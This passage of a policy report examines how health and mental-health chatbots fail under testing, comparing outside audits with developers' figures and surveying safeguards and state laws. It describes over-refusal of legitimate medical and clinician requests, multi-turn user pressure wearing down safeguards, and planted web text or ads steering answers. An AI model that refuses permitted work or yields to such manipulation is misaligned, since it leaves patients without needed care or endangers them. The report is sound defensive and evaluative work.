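The testers also checked whether parents received alerts. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce a few alerts.

OpenAI disputes much of this. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, but OpenAI added this to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, but it didn't say how many. This weakens the finding on alerts. Still,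 a parent who had just linked an account would have had no way of knowing that the alerts were not yet on.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said its system for estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks. Common Sense Media had tried for seven days to get accounts registered to adults moved into the teen version, which was too short to prove that the system fails. OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period, but the reported statement included no figures. Both sides could be right, because a chatbot can display more hotlines overall and still miss the conversations that need them. In the test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, none of which warranted one.

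Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, so it has little obvious reason to be harsh on this one. Its results also fit its earlier finding, from November 2025, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still failed to recognize other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025).

### The developers' own measurements

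OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It explained that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI updated its default model that October and claimed more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. The scores in the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 show why a single figure can mislead.

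| OpenAI's test (higher is safer) | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

The October update greatly improved the mental health score but did not change the score for self-harm intent. The next model lost part of the mental health gain, so an operator should retest after switching models.

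In May 2026, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and can use in later conversations. They partly answer Schoene and Canca's question about how long stated intent should count. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that the accompanying updates improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% safe responses to an acceptable 90%, or from 20% to an unacceptable 30%.

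OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released in September, reports significant gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and better results on self-harm for users under 18. The card also claims that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than earlier models, but this rests partly on a fixed set of attacks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, so a buyer should not assume that it extends to self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists mental health tests with simulated adversarial users, which are the closest match to a persistent user.

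Anthropic's results raise a different problem for operators, since some of Claude's safeguards seem to depend on the system prompt in Anthropic's own Claude app. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without that prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. In June 2026, the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 disclosed "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with them. The card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's system prompt than with no system prompt. It also noted that some answers about harm reduction were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

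People who use Anthropic's app get those instructions. But a start-up that builds a wellness chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its chatbot may have the regression without the instructions that correct it.

### Why outside and inside figures disagree

Much of the gap between the campaign groups' numbers and the developers' comes from what each test measured, so the gap alone doesn't show that the campaign groups' numbers are exaggerated or that the developers' are self-serving.

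| Test | What it tested | Length | What counted against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoene and Canca | Consumer chatbots | About ten messages | Harmful information |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Models without a system prompt | One message | A low score on an expert-designed scale |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | ChatGPT | 20 set prompts per persona | A harmful response |
| Common Sense Media | ChatGPT for Teens, with its protections | Up to an hour or more | Harmful content, a missed referral or a missing alert |
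| OpenAI | Mostly the model without its outer safeguards | Conversations drawn from difficult real cases | An answer that broke OpenAI's policies |

OpenAI builds its tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A developer's failure rate in testing can therefore be higher than the rate its customers experience, also because a filter in the finished product would have blocked some of the answers. But the finished product can fail in ways that a test of the model alone can't detect, such as an alert that never reaches a parent.

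Graders apply different standards too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that language models grade the answers against the company's own policies. An answer that withholds self-harm methods and gently suggests talking to a parent may comply with those policies but still seem inadequate to a psychiatrist who expected a hotline number.

Conversation length matters most for a persistent user. Small failure rates add up over many replies, just as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If replies failed independently, a developer could accurately report that 99% of its chatbot's replies are safe, while an outside group found a harmful reply in about 39% of 50-reply conversations. Real replies are not independent, and if safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, later replies will be worse than the average. Jamil and Schmitt's medical test showed a similar gap between first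 answers and whole conversations.

### Personas, long conversations and two scores

Clinicians should write the personas, because engineers tend to invent people who state their distress openly. Each of Common Sense Media's personas had a backstory, opening disclosures and instructions for how those disclosures would deepen. A fuller set would include adults, someone who only hints at their distress, someone who retracts a disclosure, and someone who returns the next day in a new chat. The clinicians decide before the test what a good response must contain for each prompt or stage of the conversation.

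Every persona also needs a control version that describes the same distress but accepts the first refusal. If both versions get dangerous answers, persistence isn't the cause. The personas should include people with good reasons to discuss suicide, such as a bereaved parent or a volunteer training for a crisis line, so that the test also detects over-refusal.

Testers should hold conversations that run to dozens of messages and respond to what the chatbot writes, which a fixed script can't do. Human testers do this best, but simulated users can run many more conversations. Testers should use the finished product, with its system prompt, memory and filters on, and then repeat part of the test on the model alone to learn which safeguards come from the model and which from the layers around it. They should try both new accounts and accounts with months of ordinary use, after confirming with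 the operator that every protection is active. Otherwise, they risk the kind of dispute that OpenAI and Common Sense Media are now having.

When a chatbot produces harmful content, the tester should record the message number and stop. Asking for more detail would not strengthen the finding and would create a dangerous document. With the message numbers, the tester can report what share of conversations stayed safe through 10, 50 and 100 messages, which is far more informative than a single average.

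To assess support, graders should check whether the chatbot gave a hotline number, but also whether it asked about immediate danger, whether the resource suited the person's country and age, and whether the person could understand the answer. After the teen launch, ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts got shorter, but their reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. A language model can do the initial scoring, but clinicians should read every answer it marks as severe and a random sample of those it passes.

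### Protecting the people involved

Testers should use invented personas and never recruit people who are currently at risk. Graders also need protection, because they may read hundreds of conversations about suicide. In the audit by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, members of the research team labeled the messages voluntarily and could pause or stop at any time. Employees of a testing company have less freedom to stop, so the company should limit the hours they spend on this material, hide method details from anyone who doesn't need them, provide counseling, and let graders move to other work without explaining why.

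A tester who finds a failure should tell the maker privately before publishing. Schoene and Canca informed OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic in advance, withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks, and offered full transcripts only to researchers with ethics board approval. The companies acknowledged receipt, but that does not show they fixed the problem. Doctronic's help desk also acknowledged Mindgard's report.

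If testers withhold the prompts, other researchers can't easily check the result, and a company can dismiss it as unrepresentative. But the people the test is meant to protect could come across published prompts. A reasonable compromise is to publish outlines of the personas, the scoring rules and the counts, and to give the maker and the regulator controlled access to the transcripts. After the maker reports a fix, the tester can rerun the same unpublished scripts and add new ones, in case the maker fixed only the examples it saw.

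## Choosing safeguards and counting their costs

When testing exposes a weakness, the operator has to choose a safeguard that addresses it. A crisis referral won't stop a chatbot from repeating a false dose it found on a web page, and a list of trusted websites won't help someone who keeps asking about self-harm. Every safeguard also has drawbacks, which often affect people who were never going to misuse the product.

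| Problem | Safeguard | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Ranking instructions by source and marking outside text | False statements that contain no instruction | The model may disregard useful material |
| Planted text | Limiting what the chatbot can change | Bad advice that the user acts on directly | A less convenient product |
| Bad drug advice from any cause | Checking answers against a database | Facts the user never mentioned | Blocked legitimate answers |
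| Bad drug advice from any cause | A clinician's approval before prescribing | A misleading summary, or haste | Delay and wages |
| Persistent user | Carrying stated risk forward | A new account or another product | A record of sensitive disclosures |
| Persistent user | Crisis referral | Distress that the user only hints at | Irrelevant hotline messages |
| Persistent user under 18 | Age estimation and parental controls | A borrowed or unlinked account | Adults misjudged as teenagers |
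| Persistent adult user | Trusted contact | A user who never signed up | Some loss of confidentiality |

### Commands and false facts in planted text

A stranger can plant a command for the model, like the hidden instruction to mention honey lozenges, or a false statement about a medicine that the model may then repeat. Ranking and marking deal mainly with commands.

The developer can teach a model to rank instructions by source by training it on conflicting instructions and rewarding it for following the higher-ranking source. The developer's own rules usually come first, followed by the operator's system prompt and then the user's messages, while instructions in a retrieved page have no authority. Training makes the model more likely to follow this ranking but does not guarantee it, so an outsider may still find wording that the training did not cover. Ranking also offers little protection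 against a hostile operator, because the system prompt ranks near the top. An operator who cannot retrain the model can only describe the ranking in the system prompt. This approach had mixed results in the MPIB tests.

With marking, the product's software wraps a retrieved page in a label before the model reads it. The label identifies the page as outside material that the model should not obey. Outsiders must not be able to imitate the label, and even then the text can still influence the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labeled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The word "advertisement" is weaker than an order to disregard the text, so marking could work better than this result suggests. But an operator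 who wants an advertisement to have no effect should keep it out of the model's input.

Refusal training does not help much when an ordinary request comes with false facts, because it teaches a model to recognize dangerous requests. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers gave models deliberately false medical evidence. The evidence often misled the models, and the researchers found no refusals in 1,600 randomly chosen answers. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study, with nine models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false claims from realistic hospital notes and social media health discussions.

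An operator can do more about false facts by choosing which sources the chatbot retrieves. The pharmacy could restrict searches to its own leaflets and a few official sites, or require two independent sources before the chatbot gives dosing advice. This makes the chatbot less useful for unusual questions, but most hay fever questions are routine.

The operator can also limit what a manipulated chatbot can do. Goh and colleagues recommend the principle of *least privilege*, giving a model access only to the data and functions its task requires. Ordinary software checks each action against a list of permitted ones and blocks the rest, as Doctronic's fixed drug list is supposed to do. The pharmacy's chatbot does not need to read customers' records or place orders, and if it cannot save memories, a planted link cannot influence it weeks later. These limits protect records and prescriptions very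 well, but they do not protect a customer who reads a bad answer and takes the tablet.

### Cautions in the prompt and extra training

The simplest safeguard is an extra sentence in the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a 2025 study that used fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. According to Medical Economics (2025), the researchers gave 300 cases to six models, which elaborated on the invented details in up to 83% of cases when no safeguard was in place. The researchers then added a one-line caution to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said this cut the errors nearly in half.

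Halving the worst rate would still leave an error in about four cases out of ten, so a caution should supplement other safeguards rather than serve as the main one. The model also processes the caution in the same text as the false detail, which can weaken its effect. An operator who adds a caution should also test it on genuine but rare diseases, in case it leads the model to treat patients' true statements as false. Mount Sinai announced another study in October 2026 that also found safety prompts helpful, in this case for clinical choices.

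Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with retraining in *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…*. They asked five models to write notes telling people to switch from one medicine to another because of side effects, although both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names when asked, yet the three from OpenAI wrote the misleading note every time. When told they could reject illogical requests and reminded to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected the request for the right reason in 94% of cases.

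The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, instead began rejecting most requests without giving the correct reason. A model that refuses for no clear reason may well refuse legitimate requests too.

Chen and colleagues also trained two small models on 600 illogical requests paired with good rejections. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 9% to 100%, and it gave the right reason 79% of the time. To check whether the models now refused too much, the researchers tried 20 legitimate requests, such as notes about real drug recalls. Both models complied with all of them, but 20 requests are too few to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 14%. These models are long out of date, but the design is still worth copying because the researchers tested the fix and its side effects together.

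### Checking the answer and the prescription

A database check like the one in the risk-utility example picks out the medicines, doses and conditions in the finished answer and compares them with known *contraindications* (reasons a particular patient should not take a medicine). Because it checks the finished answer, it works whether the model made a mistake, the user coaxed it into giving the advice, or a stranger planted the advice.

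The nearest measured result comes from the 2025 data-poisoning study, whose check caught about 92% of harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also gives the check's precision as 81.3%, meaning that nearly one flag in five was wrong. The proportion of wrong flags would be higher in a working product, where a much larger share of the answers is sound.

The check can only use the information it has about the customer. If a customer never mentions taking a heart medicine, the check will pass an answer recommending a drug that is dangerous to combine with it. The operator can reduce this problem by having the chatbot ask about other medicines before it answers, but people forget medicines and some conceal them. A database of drug conflicts also cannot detect omissions, such as an answer that fails to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

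Another option is to make the system check its claims against sources. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a system in which mandatory web searches cut false clinical content from roughly 10% to 3%, but answers took three to five times as long. A customer asking about a medicine can probably wait. The bigger drawback is that web searches give outsiders another way to plant text, so the system should check its claims against a closed set of sources.

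When a chatbot can prescribe or change a record, Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve the action first. In their example, a hospital assistant drafts discharge instructions and medication changes, but a clinician must agree before anything reaches the patient's medication list. The clinician needs to see the conversation and the original record, since Mindgard got false information into the summary that Doctronic's physicians would read. The clinician also needs enough time to disagree. An operator can test this in a training environment by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many are approved.

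### A classifier against repeated pressure

A *classifier* is a program that sorts text into categories, and many products use one to spot dangerous messages. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested whether a classifier could protect a medical chatbot against repeated pressure from a user. They took 466 risky questions from an existing benchmark and had a language model simulate the user, writing three follow-up messages for each question based on the chatbot's replies. The classifier labeled each message as harmless or as one of five kinds of risk. If it found a risk, the software added a warning to the message before passing it to the chatbot.

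| Share of unsafe answers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the classifier | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the classifier | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

By the fourth message, the classifier had cut unsafe answers by about two-thirds. It did this while picking the correct category less than half the time, because it still flagged all but 1.5% of the dangerous messages. But more than a quarter of the answers remained unsafe. Claude did much better even without a classifier, and it openly named the manipulation in 38.8% of its fourth answers. An operator may therefore achieve more by choosing a model that resists pressure than by adding a filter to one that does not. However, when a stronger model wrote the messages, 49.4% of Claude's second answers were unsafe.

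The classifier wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless messages, and Sheoran and Hao conclude that a real product would raise false alarms on nearly half of safe patient questions. This is probably too pessimistic, because the messages came from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting over-refusal whose safe questions superficially resemble unsafe ones, unlike a typical question about hay fever. A false alarm also only adds a warning, so the chatbot may still give a good answer. Another version, built on Claude Sonnet, flagged 16 harmless messages, but Sheoran and Hao did not test how well it protected the chatbot. An operator considering such a classifier should run it on a sample of its own customers' questions and have a pharmacist read the answers.

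Both chatbot models are more than a year old, and neither had a system prompt. The judge was the same model that wrote most of the attacks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between rows.

### Remembering risk and involving other people

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect a suicidal plan that a user discloses on Monday with an innocent-sounding question the same user asks on Tuesday. OpenAI's safety summaries are notes on earlier signs of danger, meant to make that connection. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the notes at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note can affect later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, so the notes seem to do little harm to everyday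 chats. Anyone can escape the notes by opening a new account or using another company's product.

Crisis referral is simpler. The product detects danger and shows a hotline for the user's country. Detection is the weak part. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that when its filters failed to block content, the classifier had usually underestimated the content's severity. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported serious concerns about ChatGPT Health's suicide-crisis safeguards in the first independent safety evaluation of the service since its January launch.

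Age estimation determines who gets stricter protection. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what time of day the person is active and how their usage changes. If the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which restrict depictions of self-harm and extreme dieting, among other things. The model will probably classify a teenager who borrows a parent's account as an adult, and it has very little data on anyone using a new account.

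Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive alerts about acute distress. These controls help only families who set them up, and a teenager can open a second, unlinked account.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar alert for adult users. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for the alert but no transcript.

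The design's main limitation is that it leaves nearly every step to the user's choice. People have to sign up before a crisis, and they can remove their contact at any time, including during one. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be reachable. The help page mentions only suicide as a trigger, whereas the launch announcement referred to self-harm more broadly, so the contact may not be alerted when someone injures themselves without wanting to die.

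### One correct flag in eight

All these protections depend on a detector, and when a good detector looks for something rare, most of its flags can still be wrong.

If a chatbot has a million weekly users and OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% applies to them, 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This example assumes that a detector catches 95% of this group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Neither rate is a measurement of a real product.

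| | Signs of planning or intent | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, or one in eight, are correct. For half to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.14% of the other users.

Predicting who will attempt suicide is harder still. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms caught 45% to 82% of those who later died by suicide or went to the hospital after self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of the others. Of the people flagged, 6% to 17% later had one of these outcomes. The researchers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets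 treatment. A chatbot's detector has an easier task because it looks for what a person has already written. But if it only matched the best of these rates, catching 82% and wrongly flagging 5%, about one flag in 42 would be correct in the example.

Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what happens after the flag. Showing a hotline takes only a moment of the other seven people's attention, so the chatbot should show it to everyone flagged, without waiting for a human. It should also answer whatever the person asked, because showing the hotline instead of an answer would turn the 9,985 false flags into refusals.

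**Alerting a parent** or other contact on the basis of the detector alone would produce seven mistaken alerts for every correct one. Some would start an unnecessary argument, and a few could put a teenager in danger if the conversation revealed something that a violent parent did not know. If human reviewers passed on 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, contacts would receive 1,140 correct alerts and about 500 mistaken ones. Seven in ten alerts would then be right, but 360 of the original 1,500 people would be missed. At five minutes a flag, review would take 24 full-time employees per million users. OpenAI has over a billion users and a small team, so it must either send its reviewers far fewer flags or review only a small fraction of users.

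**Calling the police** is the hardest step to reverse. American schools have some experience with this, because thousands of districts use software that scans students' writing for signs of danger. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported that one Kansas district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. In a Florida district, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases. A lawyer quoted in the article said many children remember the experience as traumatic. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke, and she spent the night in a cell.

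The schools reply that the software has found dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The chief executive of Gaggle, one of the suppliers, said the Tennessee school had misused it. A counselor in Washington State told Bryan and Lurye that even a less serious alert gives her a reason to meet a student she doesn't know. These benefits are real, but sending a police officer is a very different response to an alert from sending a counselor. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates. A chatbot company knows far less about its users than a school knows about its students, and often doesn't know where they are. It should contact emergency services only after a trained person has read the conversation and found a specific, immediate danger.

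### Refusals and diluted answers

Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so a low average can hide worse service for some patients.

But HealMed counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, and patients seem to get incomplete answers more often than complete refusals. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on 60 clinical scenarios and compared their answers to doctors and patients. In one case, a model gave a doctor a schedule for gradually coming off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, but withheld it from a patient. Where safety training conflicted with clinical need, answers to laypeople included the critical actions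 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to doctors.

A doctor can examine the patient and monitor the result, which partly justifies giving doctors fuller answers. But stopping a sedative abruptly can be dangerous, so a patient who gets no tapering schedule isn't necessarily safer. The chatbot also can't verify who is a doctor, so anyone willing to lie gets the fuller answer, while a patient who tells the truth doesn't.

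Chatbots also refuse clinicians and researchers. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Fable 5 refused much more often in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), where it refused questions on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of those benchmarks, the refusals clustered in basic science, such as anatomy and how drugs act on the body. On a test of rare diseases, the model refused nearly every case of inherited metabolic disease. This pattern may come from safeguards against the misuse of biology and has little to do with protecting patients. An operator building a tool for a metabolic clinic would still have to deal with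 it.

A novelist writing about a character's suicide needs the chatbot to discuss despair, grief and the people left behind, but rarely needs an accurate method. The chatbot can therefore withhold the method without refusing the whole subject, which would make it useless for serious fiction. People also often use fictional framing to get around safeguards, so the same limit on dangerous detail should apply inside a story as outside it, regardless of whether the writer seems sincere.

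People who use illegal drugs present a harder problem, because the details they ask for can prevent a death. Someone who intends to take a drug whatever the chatbot says benefits from knowing which combinations are dangerous, what an overdose looks like and when to call an ambulance. Refusing all such questions is a more reliable way to spare the company embarrassment than to protect the user. Answering them could, however, make drug use seem normal or help someone who intends self-harm. The chatbot can reduce that risk by giving warnings and emergency advice without recommending an amount, and by becoming more cautious if the person has mentioned wanting to die.

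Danielle Bitterman, the senior researcher on the 2024 drug-request study, gives over-refusal less weight. She said in Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* that health care needs much more emphasis on harmlessness, even if that makes models less helpful. She is clearly right about requests to write misinformation, since nobody loses anything when the model declines. But refusal is much harder to justify when a patient needs the withheld information to stay safe. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to decline only the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest cautiously where it can. This is a better default than refusing the whole request, but the operator still needs clinicians to check that the partial answer gives the patient enough information to act on.

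### Privacy and less guarded products

Software has to read people's most private messages to detect a crisis, and human reviewers may read some too. Stored alerts can also leak. Fortune (2025) reported that school officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots of students' flagged writing that weren't password-protected. Gaggle, the software's supplier, now requires a login after 72 hours, saying the links have to stay open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night. A chatbot company can avoid this tradeoff by leaving the conversation out of the alert, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts.

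Age estimation also burdens adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) described adults who were placed in the teenage version and had to give more personal details to leave it, in some cases an official ID or a video selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may suddenly lose it. A selfie is a greater burden for someone who uses the chatbot to discuss an illness or an abusive partner and doesn't want to be identifiable, even though it is usually defended as a small sacrifice for protecting children. An operator should offer more than one way to prove age and delete the evidence afterward.

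The last objection is that strict safeguards drive people to products with none. Anyone can download a model and remove its refusal training, and some companion apps advertise their lack of limits. A person who leaves ChatGPT for one of these loses the hotline, the safety notes and the trusted contact. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and the people most likely to switch are hard to study.

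Refusing harmful requests can still protect people, even if they could get the same advice elsewhere. A pharmacist who declines to sell a dangerous quantity of tablets faces the same objection, since another shop may be less careful. But some people in a crisis will not look for another shop, and the time spent looking gives the others a chance to reconsider or hear from a friend. Because users can go elsewhere, the way a chatbot refuses matters. A curt reply gives a desperate person a reason to leave, so the chatbot should encourage them to keep talking by asking whether they are safe and helping with whatever it can.

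## Checking the rules for health and companion chatbots, and the tests proposed

Some of these safeguards are now legal duties. California and New York, for example, require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. For each rule, an assessor needs to know whether it covers the product, what it requires, who enforces it, and whether anyone must test the safeguard by attacking the product. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

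| Rule | Whom it covers | What it demands | Who enforces it | Testing under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A published protocol against self-harm content, with crisis referrals | People injured by a violation | No |
| California AB 489 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI | No suggestion that a licensed human is giving the advice | Health licensing boards | No |
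| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with crisis referrals | State attorney general | No |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional must conduct it | State licensing department | No |
| US medical device law | Makers of software intended to diagnose or treat | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | Partly, through cybersecurity review |
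| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No, but safety claims need evidence |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | Their developers | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks | European Commission | Yes, for those risks |

### State laws already in force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may well fit this definition. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's hay fever chatbot.

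An operator covered by SB 243 must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details. A person injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. But the law sets no standard for how well the protocol has to work. An operator still has a protocol if its chatbot offers a hotline at the first message and provides dangerous detail at the tenth, although an injured user could argue that the protocol prevents very little. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft described regular audits by independent third parties, but the enacted law does not include them.

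From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed most of those who were.

The pharmacy does have to comply with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which applies to anyone who develops or deploys AI. Neither the chatbot's advertising nor its functions may imply that a licensed human professional is giving the advice, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law has no exception for manipulation. A customer who gets the chatbot to call itself a doctor is hardly deceived, but the pharmacy has a much weaker excuse if a planted web page causes the same claim, because the customer is then deceived.

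New York's companion law covers fewer products. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Its operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The "reasonable efforts" standard leaves room to argue that a safeguard is inadequate if a user can get past it by rephrasing a question, and a company with no test results would find that argument hard to answer.

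The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bans AI therapy instead of requiring safeguards for it. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The Act exempts self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy, so the maker of a general assistant will argue that its product is not therapy. The Act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this could stop a therapist from using software that spots a crisis in clients' messages, even though the law is meant to protect those clients.

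Tennessee bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law took effect in July 2026. At least seven other states have laws specifically about mental health chatbots.

### State laws that start in 2027

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion-chatbot laws of twelve states. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

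Only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law is the most relevant to persistent users because it requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention", based on clinical best practices, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. An operator whose chatbot only repeats a hotline number will struggle to comply. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, and Oregon's and Washington's laws both take effect on January 1, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

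Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A published jailbreak would be strong evidence of that capability. Taken literally, the rule might exclude every current model, since none resists all manipulation. Courts will therefore probably have to decide how likely the harm must be. A company can hardly know whether it complies unless it tests its own chatbot against manipulation.

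California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, comes closer to an explicit testing duty. From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified one. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of each type of harm and describe the methods. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

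Under the law, an operator may give users aged 16 or 17 a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations by default only if it has controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. This provision covers safeguards that weaken over time, but the law does not mention jailbreaks. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

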